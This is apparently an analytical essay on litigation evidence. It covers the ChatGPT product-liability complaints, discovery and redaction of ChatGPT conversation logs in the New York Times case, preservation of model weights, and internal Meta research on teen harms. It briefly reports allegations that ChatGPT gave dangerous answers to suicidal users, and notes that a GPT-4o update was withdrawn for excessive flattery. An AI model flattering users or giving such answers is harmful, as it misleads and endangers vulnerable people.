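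Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases, and in August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families want it treated as a product because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful.

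### An unpublished category in a user's email

Jane Doe, who is suing anonymously, had no chats at all. Her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. He also blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI. Those emails are the core of Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which the same law firm filed for her on 9 April. They revealed that OpenAI had a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons", which the firm says appears in none of the company's published policies or safety documents. The complaint mixes what the emails and other papers show with what the lawyers infer from them:

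| Documented in quoted emails or a screenshot | Inferred by Doe's lawyers |
|---|---|
| On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. | OpenAI runs a dedicated classifier for such content, and the problem is widespread on ChatGPT. |
| OpenAI rejected his appeal that day. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. | A member of the safety team reviewed the account and decided he could carry on. OpenAI still thought he had broken the rules. |
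| A screenshot from about 25 September lists a chat titled "Violence list expansion". | The reviewer in August had that chat to look at. |
| In November OpenAI called Doe's report about him "extremely serious and troubling". | OpenAI then did nothing. |

The emails are good evidence that OpenAI used this category to close an account. They don't help much in estimating how common such content is, since a company might well create a category for something very rare but very dangerous. They also don't show whether software or a person raised the flag. The phrase "incorrectly deactivated" fits a false alarm at least as well as the lawyers' reading.

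The screenshot dates from four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so it can't show what a reviewer saw in August. Later in the document, Edelson PC treats the chat titles as a sign that things got worse after the account was restored. But the complaint's opening summary places them in the account during the August review, and Bloomberg Government repeated that order of events.

Doe can swear that she heard nothing more after OpenAI's November reply, but she can't know what its staff did internally. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was "first informed of the situation", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If the November emails are genuine, that can be true only if "the situation" meant something narrower, perhaps his release from custody, which a criminal court ordered that same day. The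 judge in Doe's case kept the account blocked and told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. This was an emergency measure to protect her and didn't decide whether her allegations were true.

### When states sue

The same grades apply to a complaint from a state attorney general as to one from a private law firm, although the attorney general's looks more authoritative. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", even though the office had announced a subpoena to the company in April.

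Florida accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers, so its case depends partly on what the company promised. OpenAI's web pages and LinkedIn posts document those promises well, but the evidence that ChatGPT fell short of them is weaker. For example, the complaint's figure that about 45 percent of answers about world events contain errors covers several companies' chatbots together, so it doesn't show the rate for ChatGPT.

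Some of the press reports cited in Florida's complaint can be traced to better evidence. The complaint quotes private writings about turning OpenAI into a profit-making company, and cites news reports on the diary of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman had to read entries aloud to a jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the trial record is a better source for the quotations than the news reports. The quotations bear on OpenAI's motives, not on how its models behaved.

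The eight state complaints of 14 October add OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They also draw on whistleblowers. Repeating an admission in eight complaints doesn't make it stronger evidence. The whistleblowers' claims would carry more weight if the whistleblowers repeated them under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

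Complaints written by different lawyers also share wording. Florida writes of one OpenAI company that "as the legal owner of the technology, it directly profits from its commercialization". The Raines' complaint, filed nine months earlier, contains the same words. That sentence is only about corporate structure, but claims about how ChatGPT behaves can spread the same way. If ten complaints all take a claim from one newspaper article, the claim is only as reliable as that article. A reader can check for this by tracing each claim back through the footnotes and counting its separate sources.

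If two families who have never met hold conversation logs showing the same behaviour, the logs corroborate each other, even if one lawyer described both in identical language. They show that the behaviour recurred, but not how often, because lawyers look for clients whose stories match.

### Who never gets this far

The Raines had a case because Matthew Raine searched his son's iPhone for an explanation and found the chats, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Other families can't get into the phone or don't have it. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026. The security forces examined his devices, and the family heard nothing for three months, The San Francisco Focal reported. The family eventually found American lawyers and sued.

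Some users have agreed, often without noticing, to a contract that sends disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker resolves them. Arbitration usually allows less discovery than a court and leaves no public file. Companies can't always force users into it. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to do so in a suit by ChatGPT users over its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, although that case is about competition, not a model failure. People like Jane Doe, who are harmed by someone else's use of the chatbot, may never have accepted such terms.

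A judge can also end a case before discovery. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the court agrees that OpenAI had no duty, the suit could fail however badly the chatbot behaved. Judges sometimes deny such requests. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

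Even when a complaint survives such a motion, the court has made no findings about the chats. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. An early ruling treated the chatbot as a product and rejected the company's free-speech defence, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to bring the case. The ruling matters a great deal to later plaintiffs, but if a case like this settles before discovery, the public sees only the complaint and the early ruling, and the company's records stay private.

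## Obtaining conversation logs and technical records

A plaintiff whose case reaches discovery can demand the company's logs. One user's logs are fairly easy to hand over. In Jane Doe's case, OpenAI had to deliver her former boyfriend's chats eight days after she sued. An investigator who wants to find out how often a model fails needs logs from millions of users, which are much harder to get.

The best-documented attempt to obtain conversation logs is in a copyright case in federal court in New York. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers followed. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so they wanted to see the answers it had given users. A family suing over a dangerous answer would go through much the same steps.

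### Keeping the logs from disappearing

Under US law, a company must keep evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter to a lawsuit. Losing it after that is called spoliation. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and it never stores the traffic of business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, according to Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. A family's lawyer should therefore write to OpenAI at once, name the account and ask the company to suspend deletion.

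The Times sent such a letter in January 2024. A year later, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI to keep its logs. She refused to require "wholesale preservation", but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world protected users' right to delete their chats.

By May 2025 OpenAI still hadn't told Wang whether it would keep these chats. Her *Order* (2025) of 13 May required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that she thought it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI or to decide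 whether losing the deleted chats would bias the evidence. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the publishers' demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. OpenAI appealed, but said it was taking steps to comply in the meantime.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed.

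OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because of the 30-day delay, since chats that users deleted in mid-April still existed when Wang signed the order. The order came too late to save most of the chats that users had deleted in the 16 months since the Times sued. The publishers say billions of chats were lost (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

### Agreeing on a sample

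In May 2024 the publishers requested every chat related to their articles, with each user's question paired with the answer. OpenAI replied that it could not search for them. In a later brief, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old chats for storage, which leaves only a few details searchable, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of chats.

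Both sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they chose the chats from a list of dates and other details OpenAI had given them. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise customers' chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025).

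The sample would be useless for some of the best-known safety cases because every chat in it predates the February 2025 rule change at issue in the Raine case and the autumn 2025 updates at issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

### Whether irrelevant chats are relevant

That October, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work. The publishers wanted all 20 million. Their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of chats were related to their work, or 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample.

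OpenAI argued that the rest contained private information about people who had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object, including their finances, immigration problems and letters to partners. It also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

Wang ordered OpenAI in November to hand over all 20 million chats, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that chats reproducing articles mattered to the publishers' claims and that the others mattered to OpenAI's fair use defence. Fair use permits some copying, and to apply it the court has to consider what else people use ChatGPT for, as the National Law Review explains. Wang also cited a case in which Anthropic had produced five million records of users' prompts and the replies. OpenAI answered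 that Anthropic had volunteered them.

District Judge Sidney Stein confirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein found users' privacy interest weaker here because they had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

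The same reasoning could help plaintiffs in a safety case. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT usually handles suicidal users well, the chats in which it did so are relevant to that defence. An investigator who receives only the search results can't work out how common harmful chats are among all chats, and depends on whoever chose the search terms. Search terms also suit copyright cases better than safety cases, because software can find a copied article by matching strings of words, but a model can phrase dangerous advice in many ways.

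### Removing identities and inspecting the data

Before handing over the chats, OpenAI removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. It warned the court that the chats could still cause harm, because a description of someone's trading strategy is private even without their name.

In the version OpenAI delivered on 15 December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the parties' deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say that even this version hides some of their own names and web addresses.

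In a safety case, heavy redaction could hide the failure. A tool that strips out ages and the names of medicines might remove the evidence that a user was 15 or that the chatbot told them to take a particular medicine.

The company also controls how the other side examines its data. For the training data, OpenAI provided laptops in a single room in San Francisco, and the publishers' lawyers and experts flew in to use them. In November 2024 the publishers complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that a change the Times had requested to the machine wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times could simply have run its searches again. OpenAI says controls on the 20 million chats prevent the Times from copying or printing anything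 not directly relevant to the case.

The chats are also under a protective order. The lawsuit is about copying, so the publishers' experts searched the chats for news articles and had no reason to look for dangerous advice. A lawyer in a suicide case can't simply use the same data to search for it.

### Another 88 million chats

In January 2026 the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify about its searches. Days later they asked for a collection of 78 million more chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to clarify what it had, according to *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (Whitford, 2026). OpenAI argued that the collection was incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same pool as the 20 million chats.

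In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 78 million chats and another 10 million. She also found that Monaco had not been properly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

All 88 million chats date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are valuable because they show what the model did without the filter. Chats from before a new safety filter would be just as useful to someone investigating dangerous advice. But the 88 million chats contain no examples of ChatGPT fetching web pages to answer a question, so they can't replace the original sample.

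In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million chats had been among the training data available for inspection since April 2025. The publishers found this hard to believe because OpenAI had spent months opposing the chats' release.

### The sanctions motion

Monaco testified again in April 2026, and 17 media organisations asked the court on 9 July to punish OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of losing logs it had a duty to keep, and of hiding its ability to search them.

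The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and nearly all the logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. They also object that it compressed tens of billions of chats. Compressing a chat is much less serious than deleting it, since OpenAI decompressed chats for the sample.

The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the chats they had chosen. They say it replaced over a million because the chats had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. If the first group is only slightly over a million, the total is nearer 9 percent. The date of each deletion also matters, because the May 2025 order stopped applying to new deletions on 26 September, although OpenAI's ordinary duty to keep evidence continued.

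The accusation about search tools concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort that the publishers say began in 2022. They allege that it gave OpenAI tools for finding their articles in chats, and that the company had assembled the 78 million chats by June 2023. But in May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content.

Both could be partly true, because searching 78 million prepared chats is a different task from searching billions of compressed ones. In August 2025, Monaco also declared that 20 million records was far more than he had ever cleaned of personal details with OpenAI's tool, which is harder to explain. Perhaps someone else, or other software, had cleaned the 78 million. Redactions hide most of his later testimony, so outsiders can't check.

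The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to treat it as proven that ChatGPT often reproduced their work. They also want their legal costs. When electronic evidence is lost, a federal judge can normally only repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may also tell the jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company.

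An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In August the company told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It described its conduct as routine for a heavily contested lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

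In late November 2026, OpenAI's own timeline of the case listed no decision on sanctions, though the company chooses what to include. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had not yet ruled on summary judgment at the start of that month. Wang's March order is the latest major ruling on the chats themselves.

### What 20 million chats could show

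Suppose a court let safety experts search a random sample of 20 million chats for one kind of failure, such as giving a suicide method to someone who has disclosed a plan. If they found no cases, they could still put an upper limit on the failure rate.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in 20 million independent chats is (1 − *p*)^20,000,000, or about e^(−20,000,000*p*). This falls to 5 percent when 20,000,000*p* is about 3. So, with 95 percent confidence, the rate is below about 3/20,000,000, or 1 in 6.7 million, which would still allow up to 150 failures in every billion chats.

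If the experts confirmed 40 cases in the sample of 20 million chats, their best estimate would be 2 per million. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 per million. The precision depends on the number of chats in the sample and hardly at all on their share of all ChatGPT conversations, so it is a weak objection that the sample is a tiny fraction of the total.

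A much better objection is that the sample may not be random, or that the experts may have missed cases. The table shows how the estimate changes under some invented but plausible assumptions.

| Assumption about the 40 confirmed cases | Failures per million chats | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The sample and the search are both perfect | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| The cases come from ten users, with four each | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
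| The search finds only half of all failures | 4.0 | 2.9 to 5.4 |
| The sample omits a tenth of all chats, and failures are ten times as common there | 3.8 | 2.7 to 5.2 |

Missing chats are the hardest problem to fix, because the sample contains no information about what was in them. People may well use a temporary chat, or delete a chat afterwards, when they discuss something they want to hide, such as suicide. If the experts found no failures in the remaining chats, the limit of 1 in 6.7 million would apply only to the kinds of chats that people keep. Replacing deleted chats with others restores the sample's size, but the sample may still underrepresent the subjects people hide.

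Repeated cases from one user make the estimate less certain because they aren't independent. Someone in a long crisis may return to the same subject every night and get the same bad answer. To adjust for this, the experts would need to know which chats belong to the same account. A company can replace each account name with a random code, which links each user's chats without identifying anyone. If the company removes the link entirely, the experts can't make that adjustment.

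The search will also produce errors. At one minute per chat, reading all 20 million would take one person about 160 years of full-time work, so the experts would have to use a classifier and check the chats it flags. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless chat in a thousand would produce about 20,000 false alarms, few enough for people to read and discard.

The failures that the classifier misses are harder to count. If only a few chats per million contain a failure, the experts would most likely find none in 10,000 unflagged chats, even if the classifier had missed half of all failures. A better test is to mix known failures into the data, including ones from lawsuits, and see how many the classifier catches. This works only if the known failures resemble the unknown ones.

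### Keeping the model as well as the logs

To find out why a model gave a dangerous answer, an investigator usually has to run the model again. A single repeat proves little because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The investigator would send the same conversation hundreds of times and count the dangerous replies, then change one thing, such as the hidden instructions, and run the test again.

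Recreating the conditions of a logged ChatGPT conversation requires the hidden instructions and settings from that day, the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds), its filters and anything ChatGPT had saved about the user from earlier chats. If any of these differ, a safe answer today doesn't show that the logged answer was a fluke. A company can change the instructions from one day to the next without changing the model's name.

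A court needs an exact copy of each version of a model, even if the public can no longer use it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model named in both the Raine and the Tumbler Ridge cases, several times under the same name. It withdrew one update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, three days after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

Removing a model from ChatGPT doesn't destroy its weights, and OpenAI's duty to keep relevant evidence arguably covers them. But a plaintiff would be unwise to rely on that argument, because Wang's 2025 order covers "output log data" and doesn't mention the models that produced it. In a safety lawsuit, the plaintiff's first letter to the company should therefore ask it to keep every version of the model that the user talked to, along with the dated instructions, settings and filters. Keeping these would cost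 far less than storing billions of chats and would raise fewer privacy problems. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise is voluntary, and the weights alone wouldn't be enough to reproduce a conversation.

The investigator also needs documents that explain the logs. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI told them in March 2025 that it had no documentation defining every field in its conversation logs. Without such documentation, an expert may find a safety score beside a message and not know which program produced it or whether anything happened as a result. Someone at the company would then have to explain the field under oath.

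### The Post Office's log of known errors

The British Post Office scandal shows how much technical records can add to a system's own data. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built and run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. They could see the shortfalls on their screens but could not find out whether the software had caused them.

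Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, in which its support staff described faults and how to deal with them. When 555 claimants led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates sued the Post Office, their lawyers asked for the log. The Post Office's lawyers resisted, calling the log a "red herring" and arguing that the Post Office could not hand it over because it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually got access, and their computer expert used the log and Fujitsu's records of individual faults to link bugs to errors in branch accounts.

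The parties settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but the judge, Peter Fraser, still published his findings a few days later. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, he examined 29 alleged bugs and concluded that software faults had caused false shortfalls many times. He described the first version of Horizon as "not remotely robust". Individual subpostmasters had said for years that the system was wrong, and the Post Office had treated each complaint as an isolated case. Fujitsu's own staff had been recording faults in the log all along.

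An AI developer's bug reports, user complaints and test results can serve the same purpose. They are better evidence of what the company knew than 20 million chats, which may contain failures that nobody there noticed. They are less useful than Horizon entries for finding the cause of a failure. A Horizon entry could lead an engineer to a particular fault in the code, while a complaint about a chatbot usually describes a bad answer without explaining it, so the investigator still needs the model.

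Even the Known Error Log was incomplete at first. Fujitsu's staff updated its entries over time, and the claimants had understood that the earlier versions no longer existed. Thousands of those versions turned up in autumn 2019, after the hearings had ended. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 subpostmasters' convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the system's problems.

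## Obtaining internal documents: the Meta cases

Conversation logs seldom show whether anyone at the company noticed a pattern of bad answers, which fixes staff proposed, or why a manager rejected one. That evidence is in research reports, slide decks and staff messages. A large collection of it has come out of lawsuits accusing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of harming teenagers.

### From a redacted complaint to the trials

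Ortutay and Chan (2026) write in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that a group of state attorneys general began investigating Meta after the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. The Journal's reports followed disclosures by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee.

In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta. States can demand documents while they are still investigating, so their 233-page complaint could draw on Meta's internal papers before discovery began. Many paragraphs were blacked out in the first public version because Meta had marked their contents confidential, but Meta later agreed to make many of them public. One alleged that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had vetoed a ban on image filters that imitate plastic surgery. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly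 hurt kids* reports that the company had consulted 21 independent experts, who warned of potentially "severe impacts" on adolescents and people with eating disorders.

A log of what teenagers saw on Instagram could not show that someone had proposed a ban or who had rejected it. But this account was the states' summary of the documents, and it did not establish why Zuckerberg refused.

In discovery, the two sides have to settle how far back to search for documents. Meta agreed to 2015 as the general limit, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Discovery Analysis Litigating Platform Design Discussion Draft* (2025). For TikTok, the limit was January 2016, about a year before the app's launch. The plaintiffs had argued that the differences between TikTok and its predecessors were relevant to what the company knew and whether another design was feasible. The same argument would apply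 to a chatbot's predecessors, because if an older model refused a request that the new one answers, the company evidently knew how to build a model that refused it.

Many of the documents came out in November 2025, when six school districts opposed the social media companies' motions for summary judgment. Their 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), devotes 12 pages to what Meta knew about harms and 35 to its failure to take reasonable care, according to the table of contents.

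New Mexico had sued Meta separately in December 2023, and its case produced the first big award. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million for youth mental health, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

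Meta also went to trial in Los Angeles and Tennessee that year. The multistate case, which 29 states had joined by then, went before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in August, with four states' claims tried first. On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The trial made documents and testimony public but ended without a verdict.

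### Four pieces of research, and Meta's replies

In 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of its users about 22 bad experiences, from unwanted sexual advances to app crashes. According to Instagram's slides on the results (Instagram, 2024), which entered the court file in New Mexico's case, 51.6 percent of respondents had had at least one in the past week. This figure probably understates the share who had had any of the 22, because Instagram asked each person about only five. But it also counts minor problems, such as seeing too many advertisements, so it doesn't show how many users encountered something dangerous.

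The answers to single questions are more useful. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance within the past week. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of teens on Instagram saw unwanted nude images*, citing a court filing, reports that nearly one in five users in that age group said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images.

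Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). His criticism is reasonable, because people misremember dates and only 67.5 percent of respondents finished the survey and gave their age. But even if half of the 13 percent who reported an unwanted advance in the past week were wrong, about one young teenager in 15 would still have received one.

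Across all ages in the survey, 93.8 percent of unwanted advances came from people the user didn't know, and 68.6 percent came through private messages. Instagram's researchers therefore had evidence in 2021 that limiting messages from strangers might prevent many of these advances.

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how people are affected when they stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Meta shut the research down because of this result, while Meta says it did so because the method was flawed. Internally, the company blamed a "media narrative" for the findings, but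 a staff member insisted that they were valid, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

The flaw could be real, because people who give up Facebook know that they have done so, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Two better experiments, both large and randomised, found a small effect in the same direction, though their participants also knew that they had left. In these experiments, run before the 2020 US election, people who left Facebook for six weeks reported an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

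In a 2023 presentation, Instagram's staff reported that 56 percent of the teenage users they surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Both figures appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The presentation calls such use "a driver of churn", meaning that it led people to leave Instagram, which suggests that the company had a commercial reason to study it.

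Meta argued that "social media addiction" is not in the two main manuals of mental disorders, so its public denials that its products were addictive could not be false. Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded, because the denials were general and didn't refer to a diagnosis. Still, difficulty managing one's time is a much weaker condition than addiction, and the 56 percent were describing social media as a whole, not just Instagram.

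Instagram's staff prepared the July 2023 slides on harmful content for Mosseri and another executive. According to MLex (2026), the data showed that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. These ratios don't show how common the content was, because 2.5 times a very low rate may still be low.

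Company lawyers had these figures removed. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, testified that material was cut from the start of the slides and that his team put it back in later. He also said that the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.

Meta's broader complaint is that its opponents quote selectively. When New Mexico's lawsuit quoted an internal document that called child safety "an explicit non-goal this half", Meta objected to "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents" (Fortune, 2024). Reading the rest of the document would help to test this complaint. If the phrase described one small team's goals, it may only mean that another team was responsible for child safety, but it would be damning if it described a whole division's.

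### Proving knowledge and proving causes

The documents are strong evidence that Meta's researchers knew many teenagers were reporting harm. To prove that Meta deceived the public, some of the states also had to connect that knowledge to the executives who made the public statements. Meta argued that the states could not simply attribute employees' beliefs to those executives.

Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence for a trial. Zuckerberg had received two emails in 2019 about problematic use, and Mosseri was copied on at least one. When asked in his deposition (sworn questioning before the trial) whether Meta knew that problematic use was "a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users", Zuckerberg answered yes. That admission is far stronger evidence than the staff message "IG is a drug", which the judge also quoted.

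Metadata can help establish who saw a document. In August 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce data identifying who had worked on or viewed dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. Such data can show that an executive opened a slide deck, but not that they read a particular slide.

The documents are much weaker evidence that Instagram caused mental illness. The 2021 survey compared users who had received recent changes to Instagram with users from whom the company had withheld them. Users who had the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images and more likely to worry about privacy. Both groups were using Instagram, so the comparison tested the changes and not the product itself. Project Mercury came closer to testing the product's effect, but it measured feelings over a week.

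In June 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers left it for the trial to decide what social media addiction is, whether it exists, and whether Meta's denials were false. The settlement came before those questions were decided. The New Mexico rulings did hold Meta responsible, but the 75,000 violations can't serve as a count of injured children because they are violations of a consumer law.

A similar gap would remain in a chatbot case. A developer's internal tests can show that a change to the model produced more dangerous answers, but not how those answers affected the people who read them.

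### When lawyers edit the research

Privilege covers legal advice but not the underlying facts. At Meta, the two became hard to separate because the company's lawyers commented on studies and slides while researchers were still working on them.

The District of Columbia is suing Meta in the District's Superior Court. Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed what its lawyers had told them, then took the documents back, claiming privilege. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to return them to the District. In her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she assumed that the documents were privileged and rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege through its public statements and its researchers' testimony.

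Williams then applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similarly serious misconduct. The District only had to show probable cause, which is far less than proof. She noted that, with related lawsuits already under way, the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research to limit Meta's liability. In a footnote, she added that she had not decided whether Meta had committed any misconduct, so her order is not a finding of fraud.

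Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. One court had sworn statements from the employees and found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta.

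Williams refused to reconsider, and in July the DC Court of Appeals left her orders in place. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026), so its decision does not show that it agreed with her.

In Oakland, Gonzalez Rogers gave the states access to a similar document without finding any sign of fraud. In federal courts in the western states, privilege depends on the primary purpose of a communication. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 she said a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were business advice. Four days later she applied this reasoning to a redacted staff chat of 7 July 2023 about the slides on harmful content, overruling the magistrate judge,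 Peter Kang. The states received the full chat during the trial.

In the chat, one employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. The same employee pasted in a lawyer's instruction to make sure there was "no litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri or his colleague, which is better evidence of what the lawyers wanted. Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me". If the editing worked as the employee thought, Mosseri may be right that he never saw everything his staff knew, which would help him personally but hardly help Meta.

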